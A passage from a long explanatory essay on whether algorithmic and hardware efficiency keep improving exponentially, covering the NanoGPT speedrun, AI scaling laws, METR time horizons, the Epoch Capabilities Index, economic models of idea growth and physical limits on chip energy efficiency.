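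| Period | Time at start | Time at end | Gain | Time per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 | 45 minutes | 3 minutes | 15 | 2 months |
| January 2025 to March 2026 | 3 minutes | 86 seconds | 2.1 | 13 months |
| March to October 2026 | 86 seconds | 39.9 seconds | 2.2 | 6 months |
| Brunborg's record, October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | 6.7 seconds | 6 | One step |

The commenter had thought the competition had no gains left after the first 15-fold improvement, but the total has now reached about 400-fold. Brunborg's record gives the model hints based on n-grams, which are short sequences of consecutive words or parts of words. This change produced a larger gain than all the others since the start of 2025 combined.

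This record is consistent with Byrnes's limit on gains from tuning, because much of the progress came from changes to the model and how it learns. For one group of records in 2025, the same post estimates that ten such changes saved about 19 seconds and six engineering improvements saved about 9.

METR cites two analyses that also compare the speedrun with the original GPT-2 of 2019. In both, the compute needed fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year. That is close to the 1.7 implied by Byrnes's factors for learning methods and data, though the speedrun and nanochat have different targets.

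METR warns that some of the speedrun's tricks may work only for small models. Developers have since used at least one of them, Muon, to train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Muon is a method for adjusting a model during training, and it came from the speedrun's third record. N-gram hints may be less useful at that scale, since a large model is trained on enough text to learn common word sequences without them.

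## Does exponential efficiency make results exponentially better?

The NanoGPT speedrun measures how quickly entrants can train a model to a fixed loss. Later entrants trained their models far faster than the first one did, but the finished models predict text no better. People who fund AI research usually also care about the quality of the best result their budget can buy, which can improve much more slowly.

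Exponential gains in efficiency can produce only linear gains in results. Suppose a company spends the same amount on training every year and its methods become twice as efficient each year. After ten years, it can match its first model for about a thousandth of the original cost. But if each doubling of efficiency adds 2 points to its best model's score, that score has risen by only 20 points.

### Weather forecasts and four other fields

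*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compared computing power with performance in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding (predicting the shape a protein takes) and oil exploration. Computing power explained between 49 and 94 per cent of the improvement, depending on the field. But computing power had to grow exponentially to produce roughly linear gains.

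In weather prediction, each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a drop of about a third of a degree Fahrenheit in temperature error. At that rate, improving forecasts by one degree takes 1,000 times as much computing power, and improving them by two degrees takes a million times as much. If computing power doubles every two years, each degree of improvement takes about 20 years.

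Without exponential growth, progress would almost stop. Suppose a weather service starts with one computer and adds an identical one every year. Each tenfold increase in computing power improves its forecasts by the same third of a degree, but the first increase takes 9 years, the second another 90 and the third another 900.

"Explained" has a statistical meaning here. Forecasters also gained better methods and satellite observations over the decades as their computers improved, so it's hard to separate the effects of each.

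A linear gain is also hard to tell from a slow exponential one. Suppose performance starts at 100 and computing power increases tenfold three times. Performance will reach 130 if each increase adds 10 points, and about 133 if each adds 10 per cent. Noisy data could easily fit both. Thompson and colleagues tried the second kind of relationship, a power law, and it fitted nearly as well as the linear one overall and better for Go. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that large increases in computing power bring modest gains than that the gains are exactly linear.

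### Scaling laws in AI

AI researchers describe the same pattern with scaling laws, such as the equation that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to modern Transformers. In their equation, the part of the loss that more compute can remove, called the reducible error, is proportional to C^(−0.093), where C is effective compute. Since 10^(−0.093) is about 0.81, multiplying effective compute by ten cuts the reducible error by about 19 per cent.

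The table uses their estimate of 1.9 for the loss that no model can avoid, and assumes a starting reducible error of 1.

| Effective compute | Reducible error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.90 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 2.71 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 2.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 2.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.28 | 2.18 |

If effective compute grows exponentially, the reducible error shrinks exponentially too, but at a much lower rate. Halving the reducible error takes about 1,700 times as much effective compute. Each tenfold increase in effective compute lowers the total loss by less than the one before, so progress measured by total loss is slower than linear.

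The compute needed to halve the reducible error depends heavily on the exponent. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) uses 0.063 as an example, and at that value, halving the reducible error takes about 60,000 times as much compute.

Lu mainly argues that developers need efficiency to keep doubling just to maintain a reasonable pace. In Lu's model, a developer starts with one year's compute and uses the same physical resources each year to add to the total. If efficiency never improves, the reducible error falls by 14 per cent in the first ten years and by only another 4 per cent in the next ten. If efficiency doubles every two years, the error falls by 25 per cent in the first ten years and by another 20 per cent in the next ten.

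A lower loss doesn't necessarily make a model more useful, either. GPT-4.5 did better than o3 in pretraining but scores lower on Epoch AI's index of overall capability. Forecasters therefore also need measures of what finished models can do.

### Hours or points

Two widely used measures give very different impressions of recent progress. One is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts an AI agent's chance of success on a task from the time a human needs. The time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50 per cent. It measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

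The time horizon has grown exponentially. METR (2026) gives a doubling time of about 6½ months (196.5 days) for the whole record, which starts in 2019, but about 4 months (131 days) for models since 2023 and about 3 months (89 days) for models since 2024.

The other measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, using the method of Ho and colleagues. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the leading score has risen linearly since then, by 14 points a year, compared with a trend of 6 points a year for earlier models.

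The next table combines Epoch AI's scores with time horizons from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). Each model's yearly rates are relative to the model above it.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | Minutes gained per year | Index score | Points gained per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | | 126.2 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 20 | 142.7 | 9 |
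| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 220 | 150.0 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 1,080 | 155.0 | 10 |

Progress became more than 50 times as fast when measured in minutes, but its speed hardly changed when measured in index points. Most of this contradiction disappears if we count doublings of the time horizon instead of minutes. The horizon doubled about 1.9 times a year in the first interval, 3.4 in the second and 4 in the third, so progress became about twice as fast. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* takes the logarithm of the time horizon because this puts progress on a roughly linear scale.

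As with seconds per run and runs per hour, whether growth looks exponential can depend on the scale. Neither task length nor the index measures usefulness directly. An hour is a natural unit, but going from 8-hour tasks to 16-hour tasks may not be worth eight times as much as going from 1 hour to 2. The index has no natural unit. According to Globaia, a site that charts the data, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between models' scores are meaningful. So a score of 165 is not 10 per cent better than 150, just as 22°C isn't 10 per cent hotter than 20°C.

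### The latest values

By early 2026, METR's tasks were nearly too easy to measure the best models. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and few remained that could show its limit. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

In November, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

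Progress on the index may be speeding up too. Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. The linear trend predicted about 168 for that date, with a 90 per cent interval of roughly 164 to 174, so the model was about five months ahead of the trend but just within the range. METR's study of Anthropic, which included unreleased models, found that the company's progress on the index had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, as thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A constant number of points a year describes the leading public models from late 2024 to mid-2026 fairly well, but it may already be out of date.

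### What an efficiency trend can predict

An efficiency trend is enough to predict how much compute developers will need to match results they can already achieve. If the compute needed for a given standard halves every 8 months, matching today's best model will take an eighth as much compute in two years. Predicting how good the best model will be by then also requires knowing how fast physical compute will grow and how quality responds to effective compute.

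Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated the second of these for METR's measure. They argue that the time horizon follows a power law in effective compute, so exponential growth in effective compute produces exponential growth in the time horizon. To test this, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose developers used similar methods at every size. A single slope fitted both families well, with an R² of 0.91. They don't consider this decisive, since it covers only two families and the gains seemed to level off for the largest models.

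As a rough forecasting example, suppose effective compute grows 30-fold a year, fivefold from physical compute and sixfold from better methods. A time horizon that doubles every 131 days grows about 6.9-fold a year, which implies that it scales as effective compute to the power of 0.57. If physical compute stopped growing and methods kept improving sixfold a year, the horizon would grow only about 2.8-fold a year, doubling about every 8 months.

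Even that may be too optimistic, because developers need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods. Whitfill and colleagues assume that such experiments are the only thing limiting progress in methods. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. They applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that can complete one-month tasks with 50 per cent reliability would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay would be seven years. The model also assumes that AI researchers can't speed up progress without more compute, so a forecaster who thinks they probably can would expect shorter delays.

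Forecasts based on the time horizon have already been both too high and too low. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast that extrapolated from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Within about a month, the forecaster thought their predictions for software engineering were much too conservative.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real work. Naam calculates that, at 80 per cent success, horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports from internal use, and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap is expected, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while work inside a company often depends on other people and on knowledge of earlier projects. But Naam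 also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. If that continues, even an accurate benchmark forecast would predict useful work poorly.

### Crossing a threshold

A score that rises linearly can still bring a sudden practical change when it passes a level that matters. Chess ratings show how. A difference of D rating points between two players corresponds to an expected score for the stronger one of

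1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Suppose a program starts 400 points below the human world champion and gains 50 points a year, about the rate Grace found for computer chess.

| Year | Rating compared with the champion | Expected score per game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 9% |
| 4 | −200 | 24% |
| 8 | 0 | 50% |
| 12 | +200 | 76% |
| 16 | +400 | 91% |

The program gains the same 50 points every year, but it goes from losing almost every match to winning almost every match within about a decade. Chess programs passed the human champion in this way, and people who want the best move now ask a computer. Further gains of 50 points a year matter much less to someone who only wants to beat a human.

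To predict when a linear score will cross a threshold, a forecaster has to know the threshold. In chess it is the champion's rating, but for most work nobody knows what index score a model would need. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. At 14 points a year, models would reach that standard in about nine months if it lies 10 points above the current best, and in just over two years if it lies 30 points above.

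## Does the argument about matter and energy also hold for ideas?

Koomey and colleagues wrote only about machines. They argued that shrinking a transistor improves its speed, cost and energy use together, that manufacturers keep shrinking transistors to make chips cheaper, and that physics allows transistors to shrink much further. An algorithm has no physical size and uses no energy until a machine runs it. Parts of the argument may still apply to algorithms, but for different reasons.

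### Algorithms have no common dimension to shrink

Chip engineers had one dimension to shrink and could use Dennard's rules to estimate what they would gain. Nearly every program ran faster on the new chip.

Algorithm researchers have no such dimension to reduce. Merging sorted lists is a good way to sort, but it doesn't help factor a large number. Even on a single task, an improvement can have a drawback. For example, storing intermediate results can often save time, but it takes more memory.

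The nearest equivalents are methods that many programs share, such as matrix multiplication. A faster method speeds up all of those programs to some extent, but no rules like Dennard's predict how much the next method will save.

Shrinking also has an advantage over most other ways to improve a machine, because engineers may be able to go much further before they reach a limit. Magee (2008), in *Progress towards a “more useful theory” of Engineering Innovation*, notes that some technologies become cheaper per unit of output as they get bigger, but their size has practical limits. Nobody can build a wind turbine 10 kilometres high, for example. Magee adds that this difference affects where the limits lie, not how quickly engineers approach them.

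The incentive to improve applies only partly to algorithms. A chip maker that halves its cost per transistor can sell cheaper chips than its rivals, but a programmer may have no way to charge for an algorithm that sorts with half the work. The incentive is strongest where one organisation pays a huge computing bill, as AI companies do.

Strong incentives don't guarantee fast progress either. Magee compared three industries that each spent similar amounts on research in 1965.

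| Industry | Research spending, 1965 | Research spending, 2004 | Improvement in performance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $125 million | $28 billion | 35% |
| Turbines | $150 million | $9 billion | 4% |
| Drugs | $150 million | $51 billion | under 1% |

Drug companies increased their research spending the most and improved performance the least, although a drug's performance is much harder to measure than a chip's. Magee concludes that research spending explains little of the difference in how fast industries improve. He suspects that the spending is partly a result of progress, because companies with growing revenue can afford more research.

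Proportional gains carry over from chips to algorithms, but for a different reason. In chips they come from the geometry of shrinking, and in programs from repetition, because removing a step from a loop saves that step every time the loop runs. Neither reason determines how soon the next improvement will come.

### Copying a method doesn't produce the next one

Unlike with chips, one person's use of an idea doesn't limit anyone else's. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, calls goods with this property nonrival. A design is nonrival, and copying it costs almost nothing compared with creating it. The ability to add isn't nonrival, because a person who can add can't work in two places at once, and training a second person costs as much as training the first.

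Romer's example is a firm that spends 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. One factory with 100 workers makes 100,000 drives a year, which hold 2 million megabytes in total. (The paper gives 2 trillion megabytes, apparently a slip for bytes.) A second factory with another 100 workers doubles the output with no further design work. If the firm had spent 20,000 hours on the design instead and got a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would produce 6 million megabytes, so doubling all the inputs, including design time, would triple the output.

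An algorithm can reach more users without anyone building another factory. If someone publishes a sorting method twice as fast, a million people can use it the next day on machines they already own, whereas a chip twice as fast can help that many people only after a manufacturer has made enough of them.

A method that halves the work has a multiplier of 2 whether one company uses it or a million do. Wider use increases the total saving, but the multiplier stays at 2 until somebody improves the method.

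Copying can help with that next improvement, because everyone who looks for one can start from the best existing version. Romer's model includes this effect. All researchers can use the whole stock of designs at once, and the stock grows according to

dA/dt = δ × H × A.

A is the number of designs, H is the amount of skilled labour in research and δ is a constant. This is the earlier equation for research and technology with λ = 1 and β = 0, so a fixed number of researchers produces steady exponential growth.

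As with other kinds of feedback, the growth is exponential only because the model assumes that researchers' output rises in exact proportion to the stock of designs. If output rose more slowly than the stock, the growth rate would fall, even though researchers could still copy every design freely.

Romer acknowledges that unbounded growth is "more like an assumption than a result" of his model, and wrote in 1990 that recent history gave no sign of research opportunities running out. Bloom and colleagues later found evidence to the contrary: doubling chip density takes far more researchers than it once did.

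The NanoGPT speedrun also shows that free copying doesn't determine how fast progress is. Contributors could always start from the current record's code, yet progress was very uneven.

Owners can also prevent copying. In Romer's model, a patent stops other firms from making the same product but doesn't stop their researchers from learning from the patent. An AI company that keeps a training method secret prevents both, so its rivals may have to discover it themselves.

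### Do ideas produce more ideas?

If new ideas are combinations of old ones, a larger stock of ideas might speed up progress. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compares this to plant breeding, where a research station crosses existing varieties to get better ones. Each success can then be used to breed more.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on Weitzman's model, gives an example. Inventors start with 100 ideas, test every possible pair and find that 1 per cent of the pairs give a useful new idea. In the next round, they test all the pairs that the new ideas make possible. The table continues the calculation, rounding down each time.

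| Round | Ideas | Pairs not yet tested | Increase in ideas during the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49% |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 40% |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 51% |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 89% |
| 5 | 596 | about 128,000 | 214% |
| 6 | 1,871 | about 1.6 million | 840% |
| 7 | 17,591 | about 153 million | |

This is much faster than exponential growth because the number of pairs that inventors try here grows roughly with the square of the number of ideas. In Basnet and Magee's model, it grew only in proportion to the number of ideas.

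Akerlof's remark about chicken ice cream is a more serious objection to this than it may seem. If half a per cent of pairs were useful instead of 1 per cent, the inventors would find 24 new ideas in the first round, then 13, then 8, and after a few more rounds none. Adding an idea to a stock of n creates n new pairs, so the process sustains itself only if at least one of those pairs is useful on average, which may not be true in a real field of research.

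Cost is another obstacle. The essay supposes that testing a pair costs $1 million. The United States could then have tested 21 million pairs with its entire 2020 output of $21 trillion. That is more than enough for the 1.6 million pairs in round 6, but round 7 would take more than seven years of national output. From then on, growth depends on how many pairs inventors can afford to test, and the number of possible combinations hardly matters. Weitzman's main conclusion is that people's ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones limits growth. Growth becomes exponential if useful ideas raise income, inventors spend a constant share of income on testing, and a constant share of tests succeed.

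Some algorithms take far more resources to test than others. A programmer can time a new sorting method in seconds, while a full-scale test of a new way to train a leading AI model can cost millions of dollars.

Faster testing still can't cover every combination. If inventors can combine any number of ideas instead of just two, 266 ideas allow about 10^80 combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, so people have to guess which ones are worth trying. The mathematician Henri Poincaré believed that most useless combinations never enter an inventor's mind. Jones's model of recipes depends on something like this, because its researchers learn the value of every recipe without using resources to test it. According to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, progress in that model would slow down if each test used resources, since the number of tests needed for the next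 improvement would grow faster than researchers' budgets.

There is good evidence that inventors combine old ideas. Jones cites research finding that the share of American patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from 50 per cent in the 1800s to more than 75 per cent in recent decades.

*Innovation through Recombination* (Teng, 2025) measures recombination in anti-allergy drugs by splitting each molecule into functional groups, the standard chemical units that determine its properties. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79 per cent combined known groups in a new way and only 13 per cent introduced a new group. In 44 per cent, the company used at least one group that was new to it and that another firm had pioneered, as we would expect if ideas are nonrival. In a growth model fitted to the data, removing recombination reduces growth by 80 per cent in the short run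 and eventually to zero, because new groups become harder and harder to find.

The percentages count patented drugs, many of which never reached patients. The drugs with new groups were more valuable on average. The results support Weitzman's view that recombination matters, but they don't show that ideas make progress exponential at any particular rate.

### Information and energy technologies

If exponential growth depended on something special about transistors or software, older technologies shouldn't show it. *A functional approach for studying technological progress* (Koh and Magee, 2008) compares technologies that handle information with those that handle energy, mostly using records that cover more than a century.

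| What the technology does | Information: gain per year | Energy: gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Storage per unit of volume | 21% | 4% |
| Storage per dollar | 26% | 3% |
| Transport | 19% | 13% |
| Transport per dollar | 19% | 4% |
| Calculation, or conversion of energy | 37% | 5% |
| The same per dollar | 31% | 6% |

Exponential curves fitted both kinds of technology better than straight lines. The doubling times implied by the table range from about 2 years for calculations per second to about 23 years for energy storage per dollar. Exponential growth is therefore not unique to computing, although computing has improved unusually fast.

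All the information technologies in the comparison are hardware: punch cards, tapes, discs, cables and calculating machines. The comparison therefore doesn't contrast ideas with matter, and we can't use it to infer how quickly algorithms improve.

Koh and Magee suggest that the reason is Whitney's point that parts carrying little power interfere with one another less, so engineers can improve each part separately. Electricity transmission, the fastest-improving energy technology in the table, fits this explanation because electrical parts are easier to match to one another than mechanical ones.

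Physical laws also limit energy and information differently. Converting energy always wastes some of it, while Claude Shannon showed in 1948 that a message can travel without losing information. But Koh and Magee don't think this directly explains why energy technologies improve more slowly, because reducing waste gives energy engineers an extra way to improve their machines. They also don't think the age of energy technologies explains the gap, since it appears in every period for which they have data. They couldn't rule out differences in demand as a cause.

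The boundary between energy and information technologies isn't sharp, though. The energy stored per litre in capacitors, which hold electric charge, grew by 21.5 per cent a year, slightly faster than information storage. Despite this growth, capacitors still held about a hundredth as much energy per litre as the best batteries.

*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) found exponential trends even more widely than earlier work, with a good exponential fit for all 28 technologies studied, including some in which the number of patents did not grow exponentially. Patents are a crude count of ideas, but this is some evidence that performance can grow exponentially even when the yearly supply of ideas doesn't.

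### Faster and slower than exponential

A good exponential fit doesn't prove that the growth rate was constant. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, re-examined Koh and Magee's six information measures using curves whose doubling time could change. In all six cases, they could reject a constant doubling time and found that progress had sped up.

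One of their curves has a parameter, λ (unrelated to the λ for researchers' duplicated work). The curve is exactly exponential when λ is zero. When λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by a fixed amount each year. If λ were −0.1, for example, a doubling time of 7 years would shrink by about 0.07 years every year and reach zero after about a century. Performance would then be infinite, which is impossible, so a trend of this kind must eventually break.

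Two exponential trends joined at a statistically chosen date fitted the data about as well as the first curve, and Nagy and colleagues couldn't tell which description was right. The difference matters for forecasts because only the first curve predicts continuing acceleration.

Their data end in 2004, the year processor clock speeds stopped growing exponentially, according to *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (Muehlhauser and Rieber, 2014). The number of transistors per chip and the number of computations per dollar kept growing, at least until Muehlhauser and Rieber wrote.

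Growth in memory chip capacity slowed more gradually. For about 20 years, capacity quadrupled every three years, which is a doubling every year and a half. From 1998 it doubled every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once. Hard drives had been getting exponentially cheaper for about 30 years when floods in Thailand damaged factories in October 2011 and prices rose.

So handling information isn't enough to make a technology improve exponentially. The floods also show a difference between hardware and algorithms. A disaster can make disk drives scarce and expensive, but a sorting method doesn't get worse once people all over the world have copies of it.

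### Better chips also come from ideas

The contrast between hardware and ideas is blurry, because making better chips also takes new ideas. Romer lists chip designs among nonrival goods, along with chemical processes and mechanical drawings. If a competitor copies one of Intel's designs, Intel can still use it. Much of the progress that Koomey and Moore measured came from such ideas, including ways to draw finer lines and fit more components into the same space.

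Hardware engineers and programmers therefore both need new ideas, which may become harder to find over time. The main difference is that the chip maker then has to build factories and produce the chips, while the programmer only has to send out copies.

Developing usable ideas also takes physical resources. Romer's model assumes for simplicity that research uses only knowledge and skilled people. That is a reasonable description of some mathematics. Strassen didn't need a powerful computer to show that seven multiplications could replace eight. But chemists looking for a drug may screen millions of molecules, and AI researchers need large numbers of chips to find out which training methods work.

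### Why would hardware and algorithms improve at similar rates?

The economist Robin Hanson raised this question on Overcoming Bias, using early results from Grace's study of six domains. In those results, algorithms seemed to improve between half and twice as fast as hardware. Hanson found this odd, because huge companies with closely coordinated research make chips, while algorithms seem to come from many small groups that watch and copy one another.

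A coincidence like that suggests a common cause, and Hanson considered four:

- Both are digital technologies, so people can reason about them formally. But many other digital technologies improve more slowly.
- Engineers in both fields use better and better software tools. But accounts of the two fields don't give these tools much of the credit.
- Better algorithms drive progress in hardware. Hanson knew of no evidence for this.
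- Better hardware drives progress in algorithms. Hanson thought this fitted best with what people had said about how they design algorithms.

Better hardware could speed up algorithmic progress in two ways. A faster computer lets researchers test more ideas and so find more good ones. It can also make a known method worthwhile for the first time, if the method has a large fixed overhead and outperforms the alternatives only on large problems. Strassen's method and the Transformer both have larger advantages at larger scale, so bigger computers make them more valuable even if nobody improves them.

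Hanson predicted from this explanation that algorithms for serial machines, in which one processor does one step after another, would improve more slowly, because progress in serial computing had recently slowed. Progress in parallel computing had not slowed, so he expected algorithms for parallel machines to keep improving as before. If limits on power later slow progress in parallel hardware, progress in parallel algorithms should slow by a similar amount.

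Linear programming fits the first prediction well. Koch and colleagues measured much smaller yearly gains from both algorithms and hardware than Bixby had for earlier years, and their hardware figure mostly reflects serial speed. But solver developers may simply have used up the ideas that followed Karmarkar's work. Solvers for graphics processors, which are highly parallel, have since brought new gains.

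Problems with whole-number variables are a less useful test of Hanson's explanation. Several cores can work on separate cases at the same time, so his explanation predicts a smaller slowdown. Progress on these problems seems to have slowed, but how much is unclear because Bixby's and Lodi's estimates for the earlier years differ widely.

AI fits the prediction about parallel computing. Unlike an LSTM, a Transformer can process many words at once during training, which suits modern chips. Training methods have since improved much faster than chips, which would count against Hanson if only chip improvement mattered. But companies also bought more chips, so the compute used to train leading language models grew almost as fast as the central estimate for training efficiency. The two rates are therefore close if researchers' access to computing is what matters. Spending and research staff also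 grew over this period, so the match doesn't show that compute caused the progress.

The speedrun shows that methods can improve a great deal on fixed hardware. It doesn't refute Hanson, though, because many of the ideas came from published research, some of which relied on larger computers.

A bigger problem is that algorithms and hardware may not improve at such similar rates. Hanson's examples included the planning model with the 43-million-fold speed-up and physics simulations selected because their software had improved. Sherry and Thompson tried to avoid selecting for success in their later survey. They found that the typical family of algorithms improved more slowly than hardware, and that the rates varied enormously between families. All the families had access to the same improving hardware, so hardware alone can't explain the differences between them.

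Access to hardware still matters for policy. Hanson concluded that governments should favour research on hardware over research on algorithms, because better algorithms would follow anyway, if a little later. On Overcoming Bias, the same reasoning led to lower expectations for algorithms that improve themselves. Under Tadepalli's central estimate for AI research on a fixed number of chips, progress could speed up if research effort is measured by staff growth alone, but not if computing power for experiments is also counted.

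## How far can hardware and algorithms improve before they hit limits?

If better hardware drives much of the progress in algorithms, as Hanson suspected, a limit on hardware could also hold back algorithms. Physics sets a minimum amount of energy that a computer must use for a calculation, which researchers can estimate roughly. Mathematics also sets a minimum number of calculations for a task, but nobody knows that number for most useful tasks.

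### The least energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must give off some heat whenever it erases information. Suppose a memory cell holds one bit, either 0 or 1, and the computer resets it to 0. The cell had two possible states and now has only one. By the second law of thermodynamics, the disorder that has gone from the cell must reappear in its surroundings as heat. The least energy this takes, the Landauer limit, is

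E = k × T × ln 2.

T is the temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero), k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the limit is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. One joule, roughly the energy needed to lift an apple one metre, could therefore erase about 3 × 10^20 bits.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) converts this limit into FLOP per joule. An operation on 8-bit numbers usually takes two inputs and produces one output, so it loses 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps, which gives a ceiling of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Current chips achieve about 10^13 FLOP per joule, so their efficiency could improve by a factor of about 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude.

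That is about 22 doublings, which would take 56 years at the pace since 2000 (one every 2.6 years) or 34 years at the earlier pace (one every 1.57 years). If each operation had to erase 100 bits instead of 10, the room for improvement would be ten times smaller, but at the slower pace chips would reach the limit only about 9 years sooner. Feynman's 1985 estimate left room for a similar improvement in 2009, a factor of 2.5 million. Chips have improved since then, so the two estimates don't agree exactly.

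Cooling a computer lowers the Landauer limit, but it doesn't lower the minimum total energy once refrigeration is included. *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that uses an estimated five times the Landauer limit at −269°C. The limit at that temperature is about 70 times lower than at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator would need about 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from there into a warm room. That work cancels the reduction, and real refrigerators need much more.

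Computing faster also takes more energy. According to *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026), a computer can reach the lower limit on energy use only if it stays in equilibrium throughout, which would take forever, so any computer that finishes its work must use more energy than that.

### Present chips will reach their limits sooner

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how far chips could improve without a change in the basic technology. It considers calculations on 4-bit numbers, which take the least energy, and identifies two main uses of energy.

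Processors use some of their energy to switch transistors. If a transistor stored a bit with only the Landauer minimum energy, random thermal motion would often flip it, so a reliable transistor needs 10 to 100 times as much. A calculation also takes many transistors. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers has about 300, of which perhaps 30 switch each time. Including the circuits that control it, the number that switch could rise to 3,000.

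The other cost is charging the wires between transistors:

energy = capacitance per metre × length of each wire × number of wires × V².

Smaller transistors allow shorter wires, but the wires' capacitance per metre barely changed between 2007 and 2022. Lowering the voltage from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 would cut the energy used by a factor of 49, but the leakage that ended Dennard scaling makes that very hard. Ho and colleagues treat 0.1 volts as the most optimistic case. In the middle of their estimated ranges, the wires use about as much energy as the transistors.

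Their central estimate is a maximum of 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule. That is 207 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip at the time, after adjusting for its use of 16-bit numbers. The table shows how long such gains would last, including estimates one standard deviation lower and higher.

| Limit | Headroom | Doublings | Years at 2.6 years each | Years at 1.57 years each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
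| Present technology, low estimate | 41 | 5.4 | 14 | 8 |
| Present technology, central estimate | 207 | 7.7 | 20 | 12 |
| Present technology, high estimate | 1,040 | 10 | 26 | 16 |
| Landauer limit | 3 million | 22 | 56 | 34 |

The first three rows count from 2023, so at the pace since 2000 the central estimate would run out in about 2043.

Progress could also slow before then. In June 2026 IBM announced a chip technology that stacks transistors on top of one another. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reports that it is up to 70 per cent more energy-efficient than the technology IBM announced in 2021. At that rate efficiency doubles every six and a half years, and a 207-fold gain would take ten improvements of 70 per cent. Designers also save energy in other ways, so the efficiency of finished chips can grow faster than this.

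Electricity will also make up a larger share of the cost of computing if chips get cheaper. Ho and colleagues calculate that an H100 chip cost about $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Even if manufacturers gave the chips away, the total cost would fall only 11-fold. After that, calculations could get cheaper only if chips used less energy per calculation or electricity prices fell.

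The world could still get more computing power by making more chips. Forethought estimates that AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity and that this share could rise 100-fold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together these would allow 300,000 times as much computing, but each calculation would use as much energy as before.

### Reversible computing

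The Landauer limit applies only when a computer loses information. A program that adds 3 and 5 and keeps only the answer, 8, loses information because the original numbers can't be worked out from it. If the program also keeps the 3, it can recover the 5 by subtraction. Reversible computing uses only steps that a machine could run backwards, so in principle it could use less energy than the limit allows for ordinary computing.

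Reversible computing could also avoid a much larger waste in present chips, which turn most of the energy stored in a transistor into heat when it switches. A reversible circuit recovers part of that energy for the next operation. Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* compares a reversible circuit to a pendulum and an ordinary circuit to a hammer.

Computer scientists have known since the 1960s that reversible computers were theoretically possible. Vaire Computing, a London company, has built a test chip called Ice River that cut power use by around 30 per cent, according to TechRadar's *More like a pendulum than a hammer*. For the same work, that is about a 1.4-fold gain in efficiency, or half a doubling. The company calls the chip a proof of concept. Ho and colleagues left reversible designs out of their estimate because chip makers would have to redesign their circuits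 substantially to use them.

### The least work a task needs

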